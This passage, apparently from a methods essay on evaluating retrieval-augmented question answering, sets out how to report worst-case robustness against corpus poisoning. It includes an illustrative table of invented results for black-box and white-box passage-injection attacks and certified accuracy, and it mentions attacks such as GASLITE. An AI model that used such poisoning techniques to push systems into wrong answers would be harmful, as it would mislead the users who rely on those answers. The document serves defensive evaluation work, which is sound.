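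The objection about users is the strongest. If nobody is trying to cause a failure, the average over realistic queries is the best forecast of how many users will get a bad answer, and the worst possible typo matters little. One exception is when many people copy a prompt template from a third party, because an attacker could alter it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* describes a black-box attack of this kind. For most services, though, worst-case testing is more urgent for documents than for queries.

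### A minimum report

To bound the worst case, a benchmark has to report several numbers for the same system. The invented results below are for a system that answers 80% of questions correctly before any attack and decides by majority vote.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set and attacker's goal | One added passage of up to 100 tokens per question, in a collection of one million; success means a wrong answer |
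| Average-case accuracy | 79% with a randomly chosen ordinary passage on the same subject |
| Sampled worst case, with the number of tries | 74% for the worst of 20 such passages |
| Black-box attack, by search budget | 72% after 100 trial queries, 68% after 1,000, 66% after 10,000 |
| White-box attack, by search budget | 70% after 30 steps, 61% after 100, 59% after 300 |
| Certified accuracy | 45% against any one corrupted passage |

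This table shows that worst-case accuracy is between 45% and 59%. The average alone would have shown only that it was no higher than 79%.

A benchmark has to describe its perturbation set first because every other number depends on it. The description should include the size of the collection and the top-k cut-off, both of which can change a success rate several times over. People should also check that the most damaging examples still have the same correct answer, and the tester should score the sampled worst case on fresh runs to rule out noise.

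A benchmark should report the whole curve of attack success against budget, as in the multilingual E5 example. A curve that levels off is encouraging, but a different search might still do better, so testers should run several attacks, including one without gradients and one that simply pastes in the question. They should count a question as failed if any attack succeeds. The report should also state what each attacker knew about the model, the collection and the questions, because GASLITE's success depended heavily on knowing the questions.

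The benchmark would have to report the certified figure together with its assumptions, including how many corrupted passages it allows and whether the guarantee covers the answer or only a vector. Without a certificate, the guaranteed lower bound on worst-case accuracy is zero, however many attacks have failed.
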